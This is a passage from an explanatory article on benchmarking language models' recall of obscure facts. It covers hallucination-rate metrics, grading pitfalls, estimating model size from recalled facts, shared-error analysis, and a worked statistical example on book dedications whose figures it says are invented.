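| Hallucination rate | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Omniscience Index | −14 | 40 | 4 |

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly. People often misread it as the share of all answers that are false. In Jackson and colleagues' results, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 39 correctly. Of the other 61, it answered about 49 (81%) wrongly.

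The rate also covers different questions for different models. Only the hardest questions remain in a stronger model's denominator, while a weaker model's also includes many easier ones.

### Results from October and November 2026

In late October, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

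Each rate needs an accuracy figure beside it, and the formulas make it possible to work one out from the Index:

accuracy = (Index ÷ 100 + hallucination rate) ÷ (1 + hallucination rate)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page lists Index scores of 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. The third-highest score is 46, for Claude Fable 5.1, so Argon scored at most 46, which puts an upper limit on its accuracy.

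| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 59% | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most about 48% | 2–4 |

Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Opus 5.5 would score higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, and Carbon would score higher if the penalty were larger. Argon gave the fewest wrong answers, but it abstained or was only partly right on at least half of the questions.

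GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't mean that most of its answers were false. If it got 65% of the questions right, as Opus 5.5 did, it gave about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions. At 50% accuracy, it would have given about 30.

A model that knows little can still have a very low rate. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. The Index has a milder form of this weakness, because a model that never answers scores 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in 2025. It would now be far behind the leaders.

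### Hedged and partly right answers

Under AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, a reply counts as "not attempted" if the model says it doesn't know, even if it also names the right answer as a possibility. In one example, the question is who came up with the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the right answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it isn't aware but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Ginet.

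SimpleQA's instructions are more lenient toward hedged answers. A model can express doubt and still get full credit, as long as it gives the right answer without contradicting it.

Such rules can change the results a lot. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gives 20 confident wrong answers and 20 hedged wrong guesses, and abstains on the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 33% if the hedged guesses count as abstentions and 67% if they count as wrong. In a real case that Moon found, one grading method counted 20% of a model's replies as abstentions, while another, which looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence, counted 1%.

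Partly right answers cause similar trouble. AA-Omniscience gives "25" a partial grade when the reference answer is 24.8, which earns no points but doesn't count as a hallucination. Its grading instructions aren't fully consistent. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" gets only a partial grade when the reference is 28 million. An answer of 1.75 is also correct for a height of 1.73 metres, despite a general rule that numbers must be correct to the last significant figure.

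Scoring also needs clear rules for first names given without surnames. Under the instructions, "Michelle" counts as a correct name for Barack Obama's wife because the surname is obvious. "Michael" would be a poor answer to the question about Chinua Achebe's dedication because it could refer to many people.

### Errors by the grader

Most of these tests use a language model to grade answers, because simple text matching makes more mistakes. The technical report *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-language models, notes that models don't reliably follow formatting instructions, so a program that looks for the answer in a fixed place can mark right answers as wrong.

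Moon compared two kinds of grader, a language model and text matching, with checked labels on 240 random replies. The language model's grades matched the labels on 97.1% of the replies, and text matching's grades did on 83.8%. On 60 other replies where the two graders disagreed, the language model was right 86.7% of the time and text matching was right 10% of the time.

Even a small grading error rate matters when most answers are wrong. If a model names 5% of the dedicatees correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest, and the grader accepts 2% of the wrong answers, the measured accuracy will be 6.9%. More than a quarter of the answers marked correct would then be grading errors. For rarely mentioned facts, someone should therefore check a sample of the answers marked wrong and every answer marked correct, which takes little work because so few are.

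### Instructions and question selection

A model's hallucination rate depends on the instructions it receives. GPT-5-mini's rate, calculated from Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA figures, is 25% with the bare question and 98% with the instruction to guess. AA-Omniscience discourages guessing by telling models that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Results from the two tests therefore aren't comparable, even for the same model.

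Instructions that don't mention confidence can also change how often models abstain. With the standard rule and a target of 0.75, Moon's models abstained on 20% of questions. They abstained on 9% when the prompt also asked for a brief answer, and on 55% when the prompt gave no target but included a sentence permitting them to abstain.

Test makers also tend to select questions that earlier models failed. Jackson and colleagues checked that their questions were hard enough by trying them on models from many laboratories, much as Haas and colleagues did for SimpleQA Verified. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed.

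Removing questions affects each measure differently. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. If the test maker removes 50 of the questions it got right, its accuracy drops from 60% to 20% and its Index from 40 to −20, but its hallucination rate stays at 50%. If the test maker also removes questions on which the model abstained and keeps those it got wrong, the hallucination rate rises. Keeping only questions that particular models answered wrongly therefore inflates the hallucination rates of those models and probably of closely related ones.

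## Estimating a model's size from the facts it recalls

Developers don't publish the parameter counts of most commercial models. A test of rarely mentioned facts can give a rough estimate, because a model needs room in its parameters for each such fact it can recall.

A model can learn a skill without storing every case separately. One general procedure covers every multiplication, so better training can let a small model multiply as well as a large one. But a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as who a novel is dedicated to, however well it reasons.

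### Measuring facts in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Each extra bit doubles the number of options, so:

bits needed = log₂(number of equally likely answers)

Storing a birthday takes about 8.5 bits, and one name out of a million takes about 20. Anything that narrows the options reduces the bits needed. In Li's example, a model that has stored only that an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025 still needs about 9 bits for the year. A dedication to the author's spouse takes very few bits if the model has already stored who the author married.

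In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits a model can hold. They trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. These details come to about 47.6 bits per person. They used the probabilities a model gave to the right details to calculate how much it must have stored.

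When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much a trained model shortened the description of those strings. As they added data, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision went unused.

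Other experiments give lower figures. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimates 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 for random labels. All four studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to size, but the exact figure depends on the data and the training. Two bits per parameter is a reasonable working value for facts that appear very often in the training data.

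### Room for a million dedications

Storing the dedicatees of a million books at 20 bits each would take 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 10 million parameters, or 0.001% of a model with a trillion parameters. Even if the model stored dedications a hundred times less efficiently because it rarely saw them, they would take up only 0.1% of its parameters.

All the dedications together would therefore fit in the model. Models miss them partly because they rarely see each one in training and partly because other facts compete for the same space. A hundred billion facts of 20 bits each would fill the trillion-parameter model. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising Wikidata alone would take about a trillion parameters.

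Allen-Zhu and Li tested this competition directly. They kept 100 exposures for each useful biography but added seven times as much text about other people, drawn from a pool so large that most people in it never appeared. The models stored up to 20 times less of the useful material. When the added text instead repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did not reduce how much useful material the models stored.

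More repetition made up for most of the loss. With 1,000 exposures to each useful biography, the models stored only 1.3 times less than with 100 exposures and no added text. Starting each useful passage with a marker, similar to a website's name, reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. The experiments used small models and invented people, but the results suggest that a large number of facts seen once can stop a model from learning facts it sees fairly often.

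### How Li built the questions

Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, released Incompressible Knowledge Probes in April 2026. He got the idea from asking each new model about Hackergame, a hacking contest at his old university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li used six reference models of increasing ability to set the tiers. A question belongs to a model's tier if that model answers it correctly and the next weaker one doesn't.

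| Tier | Reference model (parameters) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 (7.6 billion) | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 (32 billion) | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 (235 billion) | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
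| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None answered correctly | Into what body of water does the Bolshaya Khopa flow? |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of its candidate questions fell in the two easiest tiers, regardless of the difficulty Li asked for. Li concludes that a model can't write questions beyond its own knowledge. That can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5 knew many harder facts: it correctly answered 44% of the questions in the sixth tier. It probably also tends to pick well-known facts when it writes questions.

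Li therefore took most of the harder questions from databases. Wikidata supplied 557, many of them about founding years, and another 345 ask about computer scientists listed in publication databases. Li wrote or adapted the remaining 97. For full credit on a question about a computer scientist, the model has to name the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. The subfield alone earns half credit because the model might have guessed it.

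Li removed questions that a rule could answer, such as arithmetic on years. He also left out researchers with very common names, and those in machine learning because models recall unusually many facts about that field. He added details such as a country or date to questions about places and artworks, because many share a name, such as "Putnam" or "Madonna and Child".

Wikidata's reliability depends on the kind of fact. About 95% of its founding years matched other web sources, but only 25% of its company headquarters did, mostly because companies had moved. For sculptures, Wikidata sometimes listed the foundry that cast the bronze instead of the sculptor.

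### From a score to a size

A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers. In the revised version of the paper, Li drops 89 faulty questions and fits a line to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate an undisclosed size, Li runs the formula backwards:

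parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.242) ÷ 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. The estimate is very sensitive to the score, since ten extra points multiply it by more than four.

Size explained 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimated size to three times it, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Only two models in the calibration set have clearly distinct sizes at or above a trillion parameters, so the fitted line is least certain for the largest commercial models.

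The fit also looks better because Li excluded some open models that refused very often or that post-training had damaged. Nobody can screen a commercial model quite the same way without knowing its size. In Li's separate analysis of 100 open models, size alone explained 81% of the variation.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of the network into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Across 41 such models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for the number used for each token. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a model with 32 experts that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

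Li also tested whether newer models recall more facts than older ones of the same size. Under an earlier proposal, the "densing law", the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months. If that held for Li's questions, scores at equal size would rise by 1.29 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), which wasn't statistically significant. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of equal size gained about two points a month.

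This is good evidence that facts don't compress the way reasoning skills do. It doesn't rule out some progress, because a gain of 0.33 points a month would be worth almost as much as doubling a model's size every year.

### What else moves the score

Li gives no credit for a refusal, so a cautious model looks smaller than it is. The table shows the sizes that his formula gives for two pairs of results:

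| Model | Actual parameters | Score | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 60.1% | 0.18 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 77.3% | 2.2 trillion |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 72.6% | 1.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Undisclosed | 51.1% | 0.05 trillion |

The two size estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ 12-fold, although its parameters are the same. Without reasoning, it declined to answer about three-quarters of sixth-tier questions. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

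Deducting points for wrong answers helps cautious models but requires choosing how many points to deduct. With no deduction, GPT-4.1 appears to have 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.5 trillion. With two points off for each wrong answer, the estimates are 1.3 trillion for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. Li prefers no deduction because it avoids that choice, even though a small deduction fits the open models slightly better.

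The estimate also depends on training data, because the formula assumes that all developers train on roughly similar text. A model trained without obscure web pages will score low for its size. If leaving out these pages becomes common, the method will increasingly underestimate the size of new models.

Li's selection of questions may also favour his result. He dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, reasoning that they are usually ambiguous. This removed about 15% of candidates. But suppose two models of different sizes guess on 100 questions and each gets half right. On about 25 questions, only the smaller model will be right. Removing those leaves the smaller model with about 25 right answers out of 75 and the larger one with about 50, so the larger model appears to know more even though both were guessing.

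This bias mainly affects the reference models and others that make the same mistakes, and only five of the six reference models are in the calibration set. But leaving one of them out of the fit doesn't remove the bias, because its answers still affected which questions were chosen. A better check would use one group of models to choose the questions and another to fit the line. The SimpleQA results are somewhat reassuring because that benchmark didn't use this filter. Model size explained 90% of the variation in its scores, although only ten models had published results.

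### Replication and revision

Sturgeon and Chan (2026) reran the analysis soon after its release and described the results in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li's first version deducted a point for each wrong answer. Li wrote that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero.

Small models guess a lot on hard questions, so their scores would often have been negative. Raising those scores to zero flattened the fitted line, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, whose names often matched someone else's.

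| Analysis | Estimate for GPT-5.5 (parameters) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li's first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion |
| Sturgeon and Chan's correction | 1.5 trillion | 0.3–8.3 trillion |
| Li's revision | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

Sturgeon and Chan present the 1.5 trillion estimate as evidence that the result depends too heavily on the method, and they don't consider it reliable either. Each interval in the table reflects how widely the open models scatter around one line but leaves out uncertainty about how to score the answers, so the true uncertainty is wider than threefold.

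Li replied that he had produced the paper in about four days with AI agents and no outside review. He said the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and that using only the Wikidata questions would have raised his original estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 41 trillion parameters to 163 trillion. His revision drops the deduction, which makes the dispute about negative scores irrelevant.

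The finding that models of equal size haven't improved much over time held up in every variation Sturgeon and Chan tried. They were less convinced by the comparison of total and active parameters. In the first version, predictions from active parameters had a typical error of 1.69-fold, compared with 1.49-fold for total parameters. But active parameter counts fall within a narrow range, which makes them look like a worse predictor than they are.

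Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates size using well-known texts instead of obscure facts. He measures how accurately a model recalls fragments of different lengths and compares the results with those of open models. He presents his estimates as lower bounds, which seems the right way to read any such test, since a model that recalls a lot must have room for it, but one that recalls little may do so for reasons other than small size.

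### Shared wrong answers

Shared wrong answers can also be evidence that two models are related. A museum could plausibly have opened in any of a hundred years, so two unrelated models that guess will seldom give the same wrong year. If two models often give the same wrong answers, one may be a further-trained version of the other, or both may have been trained on the same model's output.

Li measured this on the questions in the fifth and sixth tiers:

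shared-error rate = questions with the same wrong answer ÷ questions both models got wrong

Refusals don't count as wrong answers here. The rate was 56% for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, while the average for models from different developers was 2%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had a rate of 89%, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update, although both models were wrong on only nine questions. The rate for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 was below 10%. Li takes this as a sign that OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 separately or changed it substantially, but outsiders can't confirm this.

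High rates of shared errors between models from different developers are harder to interpret. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared 38% of their errors, but that is only eight of 21 questions. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different developers, so a few would probably look related by chance. Sturgeon and Chan add that the grading of researcher questions favours Claude's detailed answers, which could distort comparisons between developers.

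Shared errors are much weaker evidence when a question has few possible answers or one tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer, but also if they were more accurate, whoever made them.

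A fair test therefore needs a baseline for each question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sets one by measuring how often other models give the same wrong answer. If two models wrongly name the author's wife as a novel's dedicatee, the match is weak evidence that they are related, because many other models probably make the same mistake. The models are much more likely to be related if they name the same person unconnected to the author and no other model does.

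## A worked test on book dedications

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often an open model, such as an OLMo model, can name the person a novel is dedicated to. All the results of this test are invented to show the calculations.

The researcher draws novels at random from a library catalogue, one per author, and checks each book for a named dedicatee until 300 have one. With web search off, the researcher asks the model about each of these novels in a new conversation: "Who is the novel [title], by [author], dedicated to? If you don't know, say so." The researcher writes the marking rules first and then checks every reply against the book. The model gives 45 right answers and 165 wrong ones, and abstains 90 times.

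| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45 ÷ 300 | 15% |
| Accuracy given an attempt | 45 ÷ 210 | 21% |
| Hallucination rate | 165 ÷ (165 + 90) | 65% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 100 × (45 − 165) ÷ 300 | −40 |
| Mean score per question at a 75% confidence target | (45 − 3 × 165) ÷ 300 | −1.5 |

The last two results are negative, so a model that declined every question would have scored better on both. This model would beat it only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.27 points (45 ÷ 165). The −1.5 measures how poorly these answers would serve someone who needs 75% confidence. It doesn't measure whether the model can follow a confidence target, because the question didn't mention a penalty.

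### How precise the 15% is

Another random draw of 300 novels would give a slightly different accuracy. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval suits right-or-wrong data. If p is the measured accuracy, N is the number of questions and z is 1.96, then:

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2N) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ N)

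half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N + z² ÷ 4N²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ N)

With p = 0.15 and N = 300, the centre is 15.4% and the half-width is 4.0 points, so the interval runs from 11.4% to 19.5%.

The formula gives the range of true rates compatible with a measured 15%. If the true rate were 11.4%, 95% of tests would give a result within about 3.6 points of it, which puts 15% at the upper edge. If the true rate were 19.5%, the range would be about 4.5 points either way, and 15% would be at the lower edge. Any rate between the two could easily have produced the result.

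The standard textbook interval instead calculates the error from the measured rate itself:

p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

Here the normal approximation gives 11.0% to 19.0%, which is close to the Wilson interval. It does much worse when right answers are rare. For three right answers out of 120, it gives −0.3% to 5.3%, while the Wilson interval is 0.9% to 7.1%. The negative lower bound is impossible for an accuracy.

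Asking more questions doesn't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. They recommend Wilson's interval or a similar one for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer a shortcut that adds two right and two wrong answers to the data and then uses the textbook formula, because it is easier to do by hand. For the dedication test, this also gives 11.4% to 19.5%.

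In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found the same weakness in simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, textbook intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals performed well even on small tests.

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, so the researcher took only one novel per author. A model that has learned a lot about an author's family may get several of that author's dedications right. If the test had used three novels by each of 100 authors, and results for the same author had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 books would have given only as much information as about 150 independent ones. The half-width would have grown from 4 points to nearly 6.

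The 15% can describe either these 300 books alone or all the novels in the catalogue that have a named dedicatee. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. The Wilson interval gives the uncertainty for all the novels. The uncertainty for the 300 books alone is smaller because it comes only from randomness in the model's replies, and the researcher can reduce it by asking each question several times.

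None of this covers mistakes in marking. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistical tests on a language model's raw marks, even when the model usually agrees with people. The remedy is to estimate the model's bias from a sample that people have also marked. Suppose the model accepted 51 of the 300 replies, or 17%. A person then checks 100 replies chosen at random and finds that the model accepted two wrong ones and rejected no right ones. The corrected accuracy is 17% − 2% = 15%, with a wider interval because the correction is an estimate. For dedications, it is simpler to have a person mark all 210 names.

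### Removing lucky guesses

Some of the 45 right answers may be luck. To estimate how many, the researcher compares each of the 210 names the model gave with the dedicatees of the other 299 books. Knowing a book's real dedicatee gives the model no advantage in these comparisons, so the matches show how often a name succeeds by chance. Suppose 5% match. (A real test would probably find fewer, since full names seldom coincide, but many dedications give only a first name.) The estimated share known, among the books for which the model gave a name, is:

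(0.214 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.17

That is 17% of 210, or about 36 books. The other nine right answers are about as many as blind guessing would produce on the 174 books the model didn't know. The 21.4% is uncertain, so the share known could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 24%, even if the 5% is exact.

The comparison with other books doesn't detect guesses based on the author's own life, such as a spouse's name, so the researcher should also report dedications to spouses separately. If the model gets 14 of 60 such dedications right (23%) and 31 of the remaining 240 (13%), the second figure is better evidence of what it has learned about dedications.

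The formula also assumes that the model either knows a name or guesses blindly. Psychologists once used the same formula for people trying to detect faint signals. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* explains that they rejected the theory of perception behind it after experiments showed that the corrected score changed with how readily a person said "yes", even if their senses were no sharper. A language model can also have partial information about a name, so the estimate of 36 books could change with how readily the model answers.

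### Results by exposure count

The researcher next searches the model's training text for documents that state each dedication, reads the matches and sorts the books into four groups. The last column shows each group's result after the correction for guessing, assuming that blind guesses succeed 5% of the time in every group.

| Documents stating the dedication | Books | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy (95% interval) | Estimated number known |
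|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 120 | 3 | 57 | 60 | 2.5% (0.9–7.1%) | 0 |
| 2–9 | 100 | 9 | 68 | 23 | 9% (4.8–16.2%) | 5 |
| 10–99 | 60 | 18 | 36 | 6 | 30% (19.9–42.5%) | 16 |
| 100 or more | 20 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 75% (53.1–88.8%) | 15 |

In the lowest group, the model attempted 60 answers and got three right, which is the 5% expected from blind guessing. This gives no evidence that it knew any of these dedicatees, although with so few right answers it could have known roughly five. The group includes both dedications that never appeared in the training text and those that appeared once, because counts this low are too unreliable to separate.

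The overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of books. With 75 books in each group and the same accuracy within each group, the model would have scored 29% overall instead of 15%. Two tests of the same model can differ this much just because one uses novels from a bestseller list and the other uses novels from a library catalogue.

### Where accuracy passes 50%

The researcher can summarise the model's knowledge boundary as the exposure count at which the model gets half the questions right. This count lies between the third group, where accuracy is 30%, and the fourth, where it is 75%. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the count, so the researcher draws a straight line between the two groups on a logarithmic scale to estimate this count.

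The middle of the range 10–99 on that scale is about 32 documents, which has a base-10 logarithm of 1.5. The top group has no upper limit, so the researcher assumes that it runs to 999, which puts its middle at about 316, with a logarithm of 2.5. The logarithm of the 50% point is then:

1.5 + (50 − 30) ÷ (75 − 30) × (2.5 − 1.5) = 1.94

This corresponds to 88 documents, or roughly 90. The estimate is imprecise because the top group contains only 20 books. In repeated simulations of the test, with true accuracies of 30% and 75% in these two groups, about 95% of the estimates fall between 50 and 200 documents. Testing 100 books in both groups would narrow this range to roughly 65 to 120.

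The estimate also depends on the midpoint chosen for each group. If the typical book in the top group had 1,000 documents instead of 316, the estimate would rise from 88 to about 147, so using each group's actual median is better. Correcting for lucky guesses has a smaller effect, raising the estimate from 88 to about 98.

Researchers who study perception have long estimated thresholds like this. They plot performance against the strength of a signal, such as the brightness of a light, and fit a curve. *Fitting the psychometric function* describes such curves with four parameters, which correspond to these in a test of facts:

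accuracy = g + (m − g) × S(a + b × log(count))

S is again an S-shaped function, and a and b set its position and steepness. The lower limit g is the accuracy from guessing alone, and m is the highest accuracy the model reaches, no matter how often the text states a fact. If m is below 100%, the model sometimes fails on even the most common facts, perhaps because it declines to answer too often.

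People in perception experiments also make errors unrelated to the signal, for example when their attention lapses. Wichmann and Hill, in *The Psychometric Function I*, show that ignoring these errors can seriously bias the fitted curve. They also recommend simulation for small data sets, because standard tests can mislead. The researcher should fit the curve to the 300 individual books rather than the four group averages, because a curve with four parameters can pass through almost any four points, which would leave no way to check the fit.

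The 50% level is only a convention. The National Academies appendix gives 75% as another possible level and says researchers may choose others as long as they state them. At 75%, this model's boundary would be about 316 documents, more than three times the boundary at 50%.

### Which facts the model confabulates most on

The same results support three different answers to the question of where the model confabulates most:

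| Documents stating the dedication | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 48% | 49% | **95%** |
| 2–9 | **68%** | 75% | 88% |
| 10–99 | 60% | **86%** | 67% |
| 100 or more | 20% | 80% | 21% |

The share of all questions answered wrongly is highest in the second group. The model was less accurate on the rarest dedications, but it abstained on half of them, which reduced the number of wrong answers. The hallucination rate is highest in the third group, where the model failed to give a correct answer for 42 books, answering 36 wrongly and abstaining on only six. When the model did answer, it was least reliable on the rarest dedications, getting 57 of 60 wrong.

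The last column is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a name the model has just given. The first column is more useful for estimating how many false names a set of questions will produce. The hallucination rate shows how well the model abstains when it can't give the right answer.

The exact peaks are uncertain. The 8-point gap between 68% and 60% in the first column has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the third group could really be the worst. The 80% hallucination rate in the top group comes from five books, and its Wilson interval runs from 38% to 96%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which is a sensible rule here. However, the model clearly gave wrong answers less often in the lowest group than in the second, both as a share of all questions and by hallucination rate.

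### Control questions and a second wording

To find out whether the model knows the books at all, the researcher asks who wrote each one, in a separate conversation that gives only the title and year. Suppose the model names the right author for 276 of the 300 novels:

| Answer about the dedication | Books | Author named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong | 165 | 158 |
| Abstained | 90 | 73 |

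The model gives almost all its wrong names for books it has some information about. Its hallucination rate is 68% for books whose author it can name (158 of 231) and 29% for the others (7 of 24). This is what we would expect if recognising a book made the model less likely to abstain, but better-known books also differ in other ways.

The researcher also asks about 100 invented novels by invented authors, after checking that no library catalogue lists them. Suppose the model names a dedicatee for 30% of them. It named one for 50% of the real books in the lowest-exposure group, though it seems to have known none of those dedications. The extra 20 percentage points probably reflect familiarity with the titles or authors, not knowledge of the dedications.

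Finally, the researcher repeats all 300 questions with a new wording, such as "Whose name appears in the dedication of [title], the novel by [author]?" Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, recommend including variations like this. Suppose these are the results:

| First wording | Right on second | Wrong on second | Abstained on second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 9 | 3 | 45 |
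| Wrong | 10 | 128 | 27 | 165 |
| Abstained | 4 | 23 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 47 | 160 | 93 | 300 |

Accuracy hardly changes between the two wordings, from 15% to 15.7%, but the model got 26 books right under only one of them. The 33 books it got right both times, 11% of the set, are the best estimate of how many it can reliably answer correctly. A blind guess that succeeds 5% of the time would succeed twice in a row only 0.25% of the time, unless the model repeats the same guess.

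Suppose the model gave the same wrong name both times for 41 of the 128 books it got wrong twice. Those 41 are the first to recheck, because the model may be giving the dedication from another edition, or the researcher may have copied the name incorrectly. If the answer key is right, the repeated names are worth tracing in the training text.

### What to report

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Test designs also change along the way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments, advises evaluators to record what they changed, why they changed it and how it affected the results. A published report of a dedication test should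 state:

- the exact model version, the test date and the settings, including whether search and reasoning were on;
- the full wording of the questions and instructions, and any changes made after seeing replies;
- how the researcher drew the books, which ones they rejected and which edition supplied each answer;
- the marking rules, who or what applied them, and the results of any check on the marking;
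- the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each exposure group, so that readers can calculate other measures;
- the confidence intervals, and whether they describe these books or all similar ones;
- how the researcher estimated the guessing rate, the exposure counts and the 50% point;
- the results of the control questions and the second wording.
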